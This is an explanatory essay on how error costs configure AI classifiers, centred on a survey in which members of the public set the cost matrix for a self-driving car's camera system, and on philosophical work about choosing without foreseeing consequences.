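# Choosing how an AI system should err without foreseeing the results: informed consent and its limits

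## How a choice of error costs configures an AI system

A configuration is a setting that someone chooses once, in general terms, before an AI system goes into use, and that shapes how the system behaves in the many particular cases that follow. A bank that screens card payments sets the level of suspicion at which its software blocks a purchase. The maker of a self-driving car sets, knowingly or not, how bad it is for the car's camera system to mistake a pedestrian for road, compared with mistaking road for a pedestrian. Someone who uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, sets which actions the agent may take without asking first.

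Engineers usually set an AI system's error costs, the numbers that represent how bad one kind of mistake is relative to others, but some researchers have asked the public to do it. For *What should AI see?* (2023), Chan, Dardashti and colleagues ran a German online survey in which 520 people assigned error costs to the mistakes of a car's camera system. The groups that assigned higher costs to overlooking people ended up with systems that overlooked more people than their comparison groups' systems did. This can happen because of how the system uses error costs.

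### From probabilities to decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate, or person and road. Most modern classifiers first produce probabilities, then use them to choose a category. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates these two steps with a weather example. Statistics can estimate the chance of rain tomorrow, but a forecast of 30% doesn't settle the decision whether to take an umbrella, because people differ in how much they mind getting wet and how much they mind carrying an umbrella.

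A car's camera system works the same way. For each pixel of an image, a neural network outputs a probability for every category on a fixed list (road, sidewalk, building, person and so on). A rule then turns each set of probabilities into one label that the rest of the car's software can use.

The usual rule picks the most probable category. Statisticians know it as the Bayes rule or the maximum a posteriori rule. It also deserves the name equal-cost rule, because it is a special case of something more general, the cost-based decision rule. That rule needs a cost matrix, a table with an error cost for every pair of predicted and true category. (Chan and colleagues speak of the "cost of confusion".) Write $c(k,y)$ for the cost of reporting category $k$ when the truth is $y$, and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ given the image $x$. The expected cost of reporting $k$ is then

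$$E(k) = \sum_{y} c(k,y)\, p(y \mid x),$$

that is, the cost of each possible mistake times its probability, added up. The cost-based rule reports the category for which this sum is lowest.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a shape that has a 0.6 probability of being bare street and a 0.4 probability of being a dog. Missing a dog has a cost of 2, reporting a dog that isn't there has a cost of 1, and a correct report has no cost. Reporting "street" therefore has an expected cost of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and reporting "dog" has an expected cost of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The system reports a dog because that has the lower expected cost, even though the shape is more likely to be street. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that it can be best to act as if one category were true even when another is more probable.

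If every mistake costs 1, the expected cost of reporting $k$ is the probability that the true category isn't $k$. This is $1 - p(k \mid x)$, which is lowest for the most probable category. The usual rule is therefore a cost-based rule whose cost matrix gives every mistake the same cost.

With only two categories the whole matrix boils down to one threshold. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm (reporting a person where there is road), $M$ the cost of a miss (reporting road where there is a person), and $p$ the probability of a person. Reporting a person has an expected cost of $F(1-p)$, and reporting road has an expected cost of $Mp$. The first is smaller than the second exactly when

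$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and the system reports a person on what most people would call a faint suspicion. Conversely, a threshold $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. In one of scikit-learn's examples, the best threshold for an insurance company is about 0.02. In this simple model, which weighs only the two kinds of mistake, that threshold implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

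The costs of the bank alarm's errors can vary from case to case. In an example from Elkan, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank 20 dollars by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth 20 dollars, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a purchase of 1,000 dollars, refusing an honest customer leaves the bank 40 dollars worse off than approving the payment would, and approving a fraud leaves it 1,020 dollars worse off than refusing would. The threshold for refusing is therefore a 40/1,060 probability of fraud, just under 4%. For a purchase of 50 dollars, it is 23%. Both thresholds follow from four judgements about what matters, without anyone at the bank choosing them directly. A person could make those judgements sincerely and still be surprised by the thresholds.

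Only the ratios between the costs in a matrix affect the system's decisions. Multiplying every entry by 1,000 also multiplies every expected cost by 1,000, so the decision with the lowest expected cost stays the same. Elkan compares this to a change in the unit of account. If someone rates a missed pedestrian at a million and, also out of caution, rates an imagined pedestrian at a million, the system makes the same decisions as it would under the equal-cost rule. In a larger matrix, high costs for overlooking people make the system more likely to report them, while high costs for mistaking other things for people make it less likely to, although both look like concern for safety on a questionnaire.

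### Recall and precision

Two measures describe what a setting does to a system's performance. Recall is the share of real cases that the system detects. Precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose four people are in view. With a strict threshold the system makes a single detection, which is correct, so recall is 25% and precision 100%. With a lower threshold it makes four detections, two of them correct, and both measures stand at 50%. With a lower one still it makes nine detections and finds all four people: recall is 100% and precision 44%. (The percentages follow an illustration by Chan and colleagues.)

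Lowering the threshold keeps every detection the system already made and adds more, so recall can only stay the same or rise. But the added detections have lower confidence scores, and a larger share of them is usually wrong.

An earlier experiment shows how large the effect can be in a realistic system. In *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) took one trained network and a standard collection of street photographs and changed only the cost matrix. Their "altruistic" matrix assigned a cost of 1,000 to mistaking a person for road and 10 to mistaking a building for road. Their "egoistic" matrix reversed those two numbers, reasoning that a passenger has more to fear from hitting a wall than from hitting a person. They compared both with the equal-cost rule by counting how many of the pixels showing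 people each version labelled correctly.

| Cost matrix | Recall, street area | Precision, street area | Recall, sidewalk area | Precision, sidewalk area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
| Equal-cost | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

With the altruistic matrix, the system missed almost no person pixels, but well over half of the pixels it labelled as person were something else. With the egoistic matrix, it missed nearly half of the person pixels on the sidewalk. Because these figures count pixels, a recall of 55% doesn't mean that the system missed 45 people in 100. The three matrices were also ad hoc extremes, and a real car has radar and other sensors besides its camera. Still, the network's probabilities were identical in all three cases, so the differences in the table come entirely from the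 costs.

The egoistic result also shows how cost ratios work when there are more than two categories. The matrix assigned a cost of 10 to mistaking a person for road, but a cost of 1,000 to overlooking a building. The rule therefore reported a building even when the chance of one was slight, and in the street area only 15% of the pixels labelled "building" were correct. Presumably many of the people the system missed were labelled "building". Recall and precision also don't always trade off in such a system. For buildings in the street area, the altruistic matrix had lower recall and lower precision than the equal-cost rule.

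Chan and colleagues explain why a self-driving car shouldn't simply be set to the highest recall. It would brake constantly for people who aren't there. Nobody would use such a car, so it couldn't prevent accidents, and preventing them is the main argument for building it. There is therefore a moral case for precision too, and caution alone doesn't determine the setting.

### Whether anyone can decline to choose

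Chan and his colleagues argue in their two papers that a developer cannot avoid error costs by leaving them unset. The car cannot use probabilities until a rule converts them into a category, so the system needs some rule to run at all. The default rule treats mistaking a pedestrian for road as exactly as bad as mistaking road for a pedestrian, although the first mistake can kill someone and the second leads to needless braking. If a shape has a 51% probability of being road and a 49% probability of being a person, the rule classifies it as road. Few people would choose these error costs if they saw them written down, yet they are standard, and not only in cars. Scikit-learn's classifiers use a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for two categories, although according to its documentation such cut-offs are "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

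Asking for the mathematically natural rule doesn't avoid the choice of error costs, since there is more than one such rule. The maximum likelihood rule, which Chan and colleagues discuss as an alternative, picks the category for which the image is most typical, however common or rare that category is. This amounts to using a cost matrix in which the cost of missing something grows with its rarity. The rule misses fewer rare things, including people, but produces many more false alarms. Mathematics doesn't determine which of the two rules to prefer. Even a rule that matches no sensible cost matrix, such as drawing labels at random, would produce misses and false alarms, and whoever chose it would have allowed them.

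The best attempt to avoid choosing between errors is one that Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, traces to a dispute among philosophers of science in the 1950s. Richard Rudner had argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because they accept hypotheses on incomplete evidence, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting them, and leave decisions to the people who act on those probabilities. His example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey can use the same probability and reach different decisions. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe would be deciding for both.

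Machine learning supports Jeffrey's point. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft of December 2025, repeats an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson of a program that tells human shapes from other shapes. The program may switch on an office light or keep a car from hitting someone, and one would tolerate far more errors in the office. Its maker therefore has good reason to supply probabilities and let the user set the error costs, but someone still has to set them. In the car, the probabilities go to more software rather than to a doctor or veterinarian. Engineers could drop the labels and let the software that plans the car's movements work directly from the probabilities. That might well be a better design, since costs would then attach to braking or not braking, but the engineers would still have to specify those costs. Karaca adds that the choice can also come earlier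 than Jeffrey assumes, because developers often build error costs into a model's training, so the output they hand over already reflects them.

If a default counts as a choice because it contains error costs that somebody could have changed, it may still seem harsh to treat an engineer who left it alone like one who entered the same numbers on purpose. Sterkenburg draws on the philosophy of action to distinguish the reasons that moved a person to do something from the reasons that would justify it. The engineer who never thought about error costs had no motive concerning pedestrians, and Chan and colleagues observe that choices of this kind quite often go unrecognised as choices. That is a fair excuse from blame, but it doesn't justify to a pedestrian why the system should weigh her like a patch of asphalt. The excuse also no longer holds once someone has pointed out to the engineer what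 the default contains.

European data-protection law treats a different kind of setting similarly. According to a legal summary, *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default* (the EDPB is the European Data Protection Board), a pre-existing configuration value counts as a choice by the organisation that controls the data, and that organisation has to design its defaults accordingly. The summary explains that defaults are needed because people would otherwise face a very large number of options that they may not be able to grasp. The objection about responsibility is most convincing here. A customer who leaves a setting untouched can reasonably assume that the maker thought about it, and she carries less responsibility than someone who changed it, with the maker carrying the difference.

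One way to set the costs of errors is to ask the people who will live with the results. Chan and colleagues did this, and they list as an open problem how hard it is for people to decide on an AI system's configuration when they cannot be aware of all the potential consequences. One question is whether a choice made without that knowledge can be meaningful, or even count as informed consent, which is the voluntary authorisation that a competent person gives after learning and understanding what matters to the choice. Another is which methods of surveying people, or of bringing them together to deliberate, help them understand what the costs they choose would lead to.

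## A survey in which people chose the costs

The survey grew out of the experiment with the altruistic and egoistic matrices. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, also blended those two matrices with the equal-cost rule, which they called "robotistic" because its only purpose is to keep errors down. Recall and precision changed with the proportions, but the experiment gave no reason to prefer one set of costs over another. The paper ended by suggesting that a reason could come from a moral rule, a comparison of consequences, or a poll.

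A larger team, which now included educational researchers, tried the poll.

### What the participants did

Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 volunteers gave 5,045 answers, about ten each. The website randomly assigned each volunteer the point of view of either a passenger in the self-driving car or a road user outside it. It then showed photographs of city streets from Cityscapes, a collection that researchers commonly use to train and test such camera systems. Each photograph had one object marked, and the volunteer judged how bad it would be if the car mistook that object for something else.

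There were six categories of object:

- road
- sidewalk and other ground beside the road
- fixed objects such as buildings, walls, poles and plants
- traffic lights and signs
- people, whether walking or riding
- vehicles, bicycles included

The participant set five sliders, one for each wrong category. Chan and colleagues gave each slider seven positions, from 1 to 1,000,000, with each position ten times as bad as the one before. They defined the scale relative to a trivial error, mistaking a car for a bus. A cost of 1 meant "marginal", or no worse than that error, 10 meant "nearly harmless", 100 "fairly harmless" and 1,000,000 "fatal".

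This scale is odd for a public survey, but the team had two reasons for using it. In earlier experiments, the network's output had changed gradually only when the costs differed by such large factors. The team also wanted people to enter the exact numbers the system would use, partly to find out whether the task requires technical understanding.

No screen showed participants a miss next to the matching false alarm, which matters a great deal for the results because the system's decisions depend on the ratio between the two costs. On each screen, participants filled in one column of the cost matrix. Someone who saw a marked pedestrian rated five ways of overlooking a pedestrian. The opposite error, reporting a pedestrian where there is only road, came up on a different screen, where the road was marked and one of the sliders was for "human". Even there, the question was how bad it would be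 to overlook the road.

Chan and colleagues then averaged each group's slider positions into one matrix. They divided the participants in two ways, by assigned point of view and by gender, so the four groups overlap. For example, every woman in the survey is also either a "passenger" or an "outsider".

### Higher costs, more people missed

On average, the outsiders set the cost of mistaking a person for road at about 324,000, and the passengers set it at about 55,000. Women set it at about 447,000 and men at 40,000. Women's costs were higher than men's for 27 of the 30 possible mistakes, including all five in which a person is mistaken for something else. The outsiders' costs were higher than the passengers' for four of those five, all except mistaking a person for a vehicle.

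To test whether such differences could be due to chance, the team shuffled the group labels a million times and counted how often the gap between the groups was larger than the real one. This happened in 0.52% of the shuffles for the two points of view and never for gender. According to the paper's description, the team shuffled individual answers. Each person gave ten answers, which probably resemble each other, so 0.52% is likely too low, and shuffling whole people would have been a stricter test. The gender gap would probably pass that test too.

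The team next put each matrix into the same trained network and ran it on 500 street photographs. They counted the people it missed within 46.5 metres of the car, which they took as the braking distance at 50 km/h, and within 20.6 metres, the distance at 30 km/h. They treated a person as detected if the network labelled more than half of that person's pixels as human.

| Cost matrix | Cost of mistaking a person for road | People missed within 46.5 m | People missed within 20.6 m | Recall for people | Precision for people |
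|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 55,000 | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Outsiders | 324,000 | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Men | 40,000 | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Women | 447,000 | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Equal-cost rule | same as any other mistake | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |

(The recall and precision figures count pixels over whole images. The paper also gives percentages for the missed people, but those for the longer distance don't fit its printed total of 2,394 people, so the counts are the safer figures.)

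Judging by their answers, the outsiders cared more than the passengers about overlooking people, but their system missed 73 more people than the passengers' system did. The women's system missed 49 more than the men's. Close to the car, the differences were only five people and two, which are too small to support a conclusion. Like the counts, recall and precision indicate that the groups that assigned higher costs got a system slightly less likely to report a person.

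All four groups' matrices still missed fewer people than the default equal-cost rule. That rule missed 745 people, 211 more than the passengers' matrix and 138 more than the outsiders'. The average matrix of all respondents gave 94.3% recall and 85.5% precision for people, compared with 91.8% and 88.2% for the equal-cost rule. The reversal therefore concerns how the groups compare with each other, and asking the public at all seems to have helped pedestrians.

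By Chan and colleagues' own pixel totals, the passengers' matrix wrongly labelled about 2.38 million pixels as human, more than a third above the equal-cost rule's total of about 1.76 million. Their statement, in a passage on the industry's point of view, that false positives stayed at almost the same level is therefore generous. Some of the increase is harmless because it consists of slightly larger outlines around people. But labelling of the rest of the street also got worse, with precision averaged over all categories falling from 94.0% to 85.3%.

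### Why the higher costs backfired

Chan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rest of the matrix. The outsiders and the women put higher costs on overlooking people, but also on mistaking other things for people, and the two partly offset each other. They call the result "somewhat surprising" and suspect that participants who wanted a cautious car didn't foresee it.

This is correct but incomplete. Only the ratios between costs matter, so cancelling could at most make two systems alike. For the outsiders' system to miss *more* people, the cost of some false alarm must have risen by a larger factor than the cost of the matching miss, for a pair of categories that the network often confuses.

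We can look for such a pair in the published matrices. The thresholds below come from putting the paper's average costs for false alarms and misses into the two-category formula, $F/(F+M)$. The paper doesn't include these thresholds.

| Cost matrix | Person or road | Person or vehicle | Person or fixed object | People missed within 46.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 9% | 50% | 26% | 534 |
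| Men | 12% | 54% | 27% | 550 |
| Women | 3% | 62% | 30% | 599 |
| Outsiders | 3% | 70% | 28% | 607 |
| Equal-cost rule | 50% | 50% | 50% | 745 |

When the choice is between person and road, the outsiders' system needs only a 3% probability of a person to choose "person", while the passengers' system needs 9%. These thresholds are what one would expect from people who worry about pedestrians. On this comparison alone, the outsiders' system should have been the more sensitive one.

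The pattern reverses when the system has to tell people from vehicles. The passengers rated mistaking a person for a vehicle and mistaking a vehicle for a person equally, at about 1,500, which gives a threshold of 50%. The outsiders rated mistaking a person for a vehicle at about 1,380 and mistaking a vehicle for a person at about 3,160. Taken literally, their ratings mean that overlooking the vehicle is more than twice as bad as overlooking the person, so a system that follows them has to be 70% sure before it reports a person rather than a vehicle.

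Among the four survey groups, those with higher thresholds in the column for vehicles also missed more people. This suggests a link, although four overlapping groups are a small sample. Doubts between people and vehicles may also be common. In 2019 Chan and colleagues noticed that their network mainly missed people who were only partly visible, for instance because they were standing behind a car. That was an earlier network from the same family, so the observation may not carry over exactly.

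The low thresholds against road are also less reassuring than they look. They assume that the system has to choose between "person" and "road", and in fact it has six labels to choose from. Take a shape that is a person with a probability of 70% and road with a probability of 30%. With the outsiders' costs, reporting a person has an expected cost of

$$0.3 \times 10{,}700 \approx 3{,}200,$$

while reporting a vehicle has an expected cost of

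$$0.3 \times 5{,}900 + 0.7 \times 1{,}380 \approx 2{,}700.$$

The system reports a vehicle, although there is no chance of one in this example. "Vehicle" is a sort of compromise, because the label costs little if the shape is a person, and if the shape is road, a false vehicle costs less than a false person. With the passengers' costs, the same sums come to about 1,600 for "person" and 1,800 for "vehicle", so the system reports a person. When all six labels are available, the passengers' system reports a person in such a mixture only if the probability of a person is above about 64%, and the outsiders' system only if it is above about 78%.

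At lower probabilities, the compromise label changes. Participants thought it fairly harmless to mistake road for a traffic sign, and the cost of that error was roughly 900 in both groups. With either matrix, a shape with a 30% chance of being a person and a 70% chance of being road is therefore labelled a traffic light or sign. Presumably no participant wanted this, and nobody was asked about it, because it follows from several answers that a person gives on separate screens.

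The survey's matrices do badly when the doubt is between a person and the road, but they still beat the equal-cost rule, possibly because of how they treat fixed objects. When the doubt is between a person and a wall, a pole or a tree, all four groups' systems report a person once the probability of a person reaches 26% to 30%, whereas the equal-cost rule requires more than 50%. Adding the other labels doesn't change these thresholds. If the network is often unsure whether it sees a person or part of the background, the gains here would easily outweigh the losses elsewhere.

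This shows how a reversal can happen, but it doesn't prove that this one happened that way. Some thresholds point in the opposite direction. Between a person and the sidewalk, with all six labels available, the outsiders' system is more sensitive than the passengers' (a threshold of about 23%, against 28%). Between a person and the road, again with all six labels, the women's system is more sensitive than the men's (65% against 70%), yet it missed more people. The overall result depends on how often the network's probabilities are split between each pair of categories, which the cost matrices don't show. One could test the explanation by lowering only the cost of mistaking a vehicle for a person in the outsiders' matrix and running the network again. Chan and colleagues report no such test.

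The survey also leaves open whether the reversal was a failure. A pedestrian whom the system labels as a vehicle counts as a missed person, but the car would still have a reason not to drive into the "vehicle", so some of the 73 additional people may have been in no extra danger. The outsiders may have had something like this in mind when they gave a low cost to mistaking a person for a vehicle. One participant commented that confusing different fixed and moving objects is less serious because the car should swerve in any case. If so, the system did what they asked. But the survey can't distinguish this considered view from a slider that someone placed without thinking of its counterpart from ten minutes earlier.

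### How hard the participants found it

At the end of the survey, 412 participants rated its difficulty on a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). The mean was 3.04, almost exactly the point labelled "challenging", with a standard deviation of 0.88. Participants found the survey easier than its results might suggest. People can find a task manageable and still not know what their answers lead to, especially if they get no feedback on the consequences. The ratings also exclude people who gave up before the end, who may have found the survey harder.

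In the written comments, one participant reported developing a sense of what to rate higher or lower only as the survey went on, "because I couldn't think much about the consequences beforehand". Another complained about the scale: "School grades or grading from 1 to 10 would be easier."

An easier scale would have given the participants less choice, though the complaint about the scale is understandable. If costs run only from 1 to 10, a miss can be rated at most ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for reporting a person rather than road can't go below 1/11, or about 9%. The outsiders' average answers imply a threshold of 3%. The team could convert the grades to a wider range afterwards, so that a 10 stands for a million, but then whoever chooses the conversion sets part of the costs.

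Chan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to cognitive load, the demands that a task makes on working memory. Each marked object called for five judgements with many possible consequences, and the unfamiliar sliders and units added to the load. People who run out of capacity tend to fall back on simple rules of thumb. They don't name the rule they have in mind, but an obvious candidate is to rate everything high when in doubt. That would be a reasonable way to express concern in most safety surveys, but here it moves the matrix towards equal costs, which participants who value people over property would want to avoid.

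Several comments suggest that participants learned as they went along. If so, their early answers may mean something different from their late ones, and the averages mix the two. The outsiders also saw the same photographs as the passengers, taken from the car's position, with only a written prompt to imagine themselves outside as a pedestrian. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this required an extra mental step from the outsiders only. The difference between the groups could therefore reflect how hard the task was for each, as well as what people want from a car when they are outside it.

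### How far the results carry

The participants were volunteers, probably with some interest in the subject, and most were young. Of the 509 who gave their age, 77% were 24 or younger and only 15 people were over 39. About 85% had a driving licence. The costs they chose are therefore poor evidence of what the German public thinks, and even poorer evidence of what people elsewhere think. The reversal depends less on who took part, because it could occur in any group that rates both kinds of error highly.

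The six categories limited what participants could express. All people shared one category, so nobody could ask for more caution towards children or wheelchair users, and animals had no category. The survey used still photographs, although much of the danger in traffic depends on where things are going and how fast.

The numbers come from one 2019 network, one collection of photographs and one sensor. A better network would be uncertain less often, leaving fewer cases in which the costs affect the result, so the gaps between the groups might well be smaller today. The gaps might also reverse, because they depend heavily on which categories the network confuses. No one tested a whole car, in which other sensors and the path-planning software can correct some errors of perception. Estimating the number of accidents from the 73 additional people missed in photographs would require knowing how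 often such corrections happen. Chan and colleagues neither recommend using the survey's matrices in cars nor advise against it.

The survey asked only about the costs, but the researchers think people should also judge what those costs lead to in concrete situations. They propose showing future participants maps like the ones they drew for their analysis, alongside the questions about costs. These maps show the area in front of the car, with coloured dots for people whom only one of two settings detects and grey crosses for people whom both miss. The researchers did not test the idea, so it is unknown whether the outsiders would have changed their answers if they had seen 73 more missed pedestrians.

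## Four ways of not knowing what a choice will lead to

The outsiders in the survey didn't know that the costs they chose would produce a system that missed more people. Such ignorance can have at least four causes, which call for different remedies. A map of missed pedestrians would help with only some of them.

A person is uncertain, in the ordinary sense, if she knows what might happen but not how likely it is. Anyone who rates how bad it is for a car to fail to detect a pedestrian knows that a child may run out from behind a parked van, but few know how often that happens on an average drive. More observation reduces this kind of ignorance, and an expected-loss calculation can account for what remains.

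A consequence is uncomputed if it follows from what is already known but the chooser hasn't worked it out. For example, the outsiders' system labels some shapes "vehicle" even though they can only be a person or road. Hardly anyone would guess this, but a person with the cost matrix can confirm it on a pocket calculator, without any more facts about streets or cameras.

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, which is different from thinking it improbable. Suppose a participant assumes a car can only brake when it detects a person who isn't there. The car might also swerve, perhaps into a cyclist. She hasn't given the swerve any probability, and she can't discover it by calculating with the outcomes she has already thought of.

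Someone can also foresee an outcome and its probability without knowing how she will value it when it happens. Suppose she knows that a cautious car will brake twice on every trip to work when nobody is in the way. After a month she may no longer notice, or she may be annoyed enough to have sold the car.

### The reversal as a missing calculation

The survey's reversal was mainly an uncomputed consequence. The survey answers, the network's probabilities and the decision rule together determined the result, and Chan and colleagues discovered it by running a trained network on photographs they already had. They observed no further traffic, and nobody had to think of a new kind of accident, because the survey had asked about overlooked people from the start.

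The word "mainly" is needed because the participants had no access to the network's probabilities and couldn't have worked out the result by thinking harder. Part of their problem was ordinary uncertainty about how often the network gives similar probabilities to a person and a vehicle. Some of them may also never have considered that a high cost for false alarms works against a high cost for misses, which would be unawareness. But the researchers had the missing information on their computers. A survey team can compute a network's probabilities once, store them, and apply any participant's costs to them before she submits her answers.

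If people lack only a calculation, the remedy is to do it and show them the result. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the additional participants wouldn't have seen the result either. Asking participants to reflect for longer might have helped a little with the ratios, but not at all with the network.

The same remedy does little for the other gaps. A program counts only what someone has programmed it to count. Running the network on still photographs produces only labels, so repeated runs can't show whether a car will swerve or whether a commuter will get used to the braking.

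Standard decision theory helps surprisingly little here, because its ideal reasoner has already worked out every consequence of what they know. De Canson (2024) mentions in a note in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the philosopher Ian Hacking objected as early as 1967 to the demand that people be certain of every logical truth. A reasoner who met that demand and had the network's probabilities would have seen the reversal at once, but people given five sliders don't meet it.

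### Possibilities that never came to mind

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), call a person aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware in this sense that their factories might warm the planet, because they lacked the science. Someone who forgets to consider her health when comparing careers is also unaware, even though she knows what health is.

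Because the definition mentions reflection, it also covers some uncomputed consequences. Steele and Stefánsson accept this breadth because they study how people decide, and an overlooked possibility plays no part in a decision, whatever the reason it was overlooked. The reason does matter to anyone designing a survey, because a computer can supply a missing calculation, but somebody has to think of the swerve.

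Awareness can grow in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. She has considered that her landlord may raise the rent or leave it alone. When she realises that he may sell instead, her awareness grows by expansion, because she adds a possibility that excludes the other two. When she later hears that interest rates may go up, it grows by refinement, because each outcome of buying now divides into one with higher rates and one without.

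For the car, let us say that a passenger has three outcomes in mind: the car stops for a real person, it hits a person whom it overlooked, or it stops for nobody. If she learns that it may also swerve for nobody, her possibilities expand. If she learns that a driver behind may fail to react to a needless stop, one of her possibilities divides in two, a harmless needless stop and one that causes a rear-end crash. (De Canson would call this internal growth, and distinguish it from a discovery that cuts across every outcome, such as that the road may be wet.)

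Refinement sounds the less dramatic of the two, but it can change an error cost just as much. Suppose the passenger rates a miss at 100 and a needless stop at 1, which makes the car react to a person at a probability of about 1%. Then she learns about rear-end crashes. She rates such a crash at 51, and she hears that one needless stop in fifty causes one. The expected cost of a needless stop is now

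$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 51 = 2,$$

and the threshold rises to about 2%. (The numbers are invented.) The passenger cares about the same things as before, and to the same degree. Her original rating was sincere, but it left out part of what a needless stop involves.

### Probabilities after a discovery

When people learn of a new possibility, they have to shift some probability to it from the old ones. Suppose a passenger expects that if the car wrongly detects a person, it will make an emergency stop with a probability of 0.2 and slow down with a probability of 0.8. Then an engineer mentions that it might swerve. The usual way to learn from evidence is to rule out some possibilities and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. This doesn't help the passenger, because she had given swerving no probability to scale up.

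In 2013 the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a principle for such cases, which they named reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities that exclude each other should stay the same. If $P$ stands for the probabilities before the discovery and $P^+$ for those after it, then

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If the passenger gives swerving a probability of 0.1, the old possibilities share the remaining 0.9. The emergency stop gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and slowing down gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the odds between them are still one to four. If she later finds out that this model can't swerve, ordinary learning takes her back to 0.2 and 0.8. The principle is conservative, since it changes only what the discovery forces her to change. But it doesn't determine how probable swerving should be. She could also satisfy it by giving swerving 0.5, the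 emergency stop 0.1 and slowing down 0.4.

Keeping the ratio is sometimes wrong. Suppose the passenger's 0.2 for an emergency stop came from the manufacturer's records, in which one phantom person in five leads to an emergency stop. She put the other 0.8 on slowing down only because she couldn't think of anything else the car might do. The probability of swerving should then come entirely out of the 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for an emergency stop, 0.7 for slowing down and 0.1 for swerving. Keeping the ratio would lower the probability of an emergency stop to 0.18, contradicting a figure she has good reason to trust.

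Steele and Stefánsson discuss a coin example with the same structure, taken from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You believe a fair coin will show either heads or a lion, and then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on the back instead of a lion. The probability of heads should stay at one half, and only the probability of the lion should fall. In an example of their own, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she claimed to be working. He concludes that she and the friend are having an affair, until someone suggests they may be planning his birthday party. This suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, because it offers another explanation for the evidence.

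The mere fact of having missed something can be informative too. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, describe someone who is fairly sure he sees the whole situation and therefore thinks another person is behaving irrationally. When he discovers a fact he had never considered, he has reason to suspect that the other person knew what she was doing. In the same way, a participant who thought the engineers' error costs were absurd might change her mind about the engineers after hearing about rear-end crashes.

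The principle still holds when the discovery has no bearing on the comparison. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who assigns diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, one of which the tests rule out. If the patient divides C's probability evenly between the variants and discards the excluded one, the probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, about which he has learned nothing, but it has gone from twice as likely as C to four times as likely. Piermont's rule doesn't specify how to divide C's probability between the variants, so the patient could have chosen a different split.

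Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines how probabilities should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. So if a team has already surveyed people about how bad each kind of error would be, and a new kind of error then comes to light, no formula will turn the old answers into the ones people would give now. The team would have to ask them again.

### Leaving room for "something else"

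Someone who hasn't thought of the swerve can't plan for it specifically, but she can plan for being surprised. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and adds that a person can realise there may be things she cannot conceive of. Halpern and Piermont represent this state of mind with "shadow propositions", placeholders for facts that a person believes exist but can't describe.

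The simplest placeholder is a catch-all, an extra outcome labelled "something else". Philosophers of science have long distrusted it. Wesley Salmon called its probability utterly intractable, and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose a number for prospects we know nothing about. Many authors concluded that the standard Bayesian theory should be abandoned because it needs a catch-all to describe expansion.

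De Canson rejects that conclusion. She argues that the case against catch-alls fails, and that the standard theory describes the growth of awareness well, as an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart. On her view, all growth is refinement. The swerve was part of "something else" all along, and the passenger has learned to pick it out. If the passenger had assigned 0.1 to "something else" from the start, with 0.18 and 0.72 on the outcomes she could name, she could keep those two numbers after the discovery instead of scaling them down. She would still need a reason for the 0.1, but she would need it before the discovery rather than after.

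Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp a catch-all that covers every possibility she can't name. They also want to describe people who don't suspect that they are missing anything, and who therefore have no catch-all in mind. For people who do suspect it, they accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the person thinks she may have left out. So the dispute is mostly about how to model a mind, since both sides would let a cautious passenger add the extra outcome.

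Deciding what she should do with it is harder. Steele and Stefánsson use the example of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. A policymaker may think spraying is better than doing nothing in every scenario she can describe, and still decide against it because of what might happen in scenarios she can't. They argue that her decision is consistent with maximising expected value, as long as the catch-all has a probability and a value like any other outcome.

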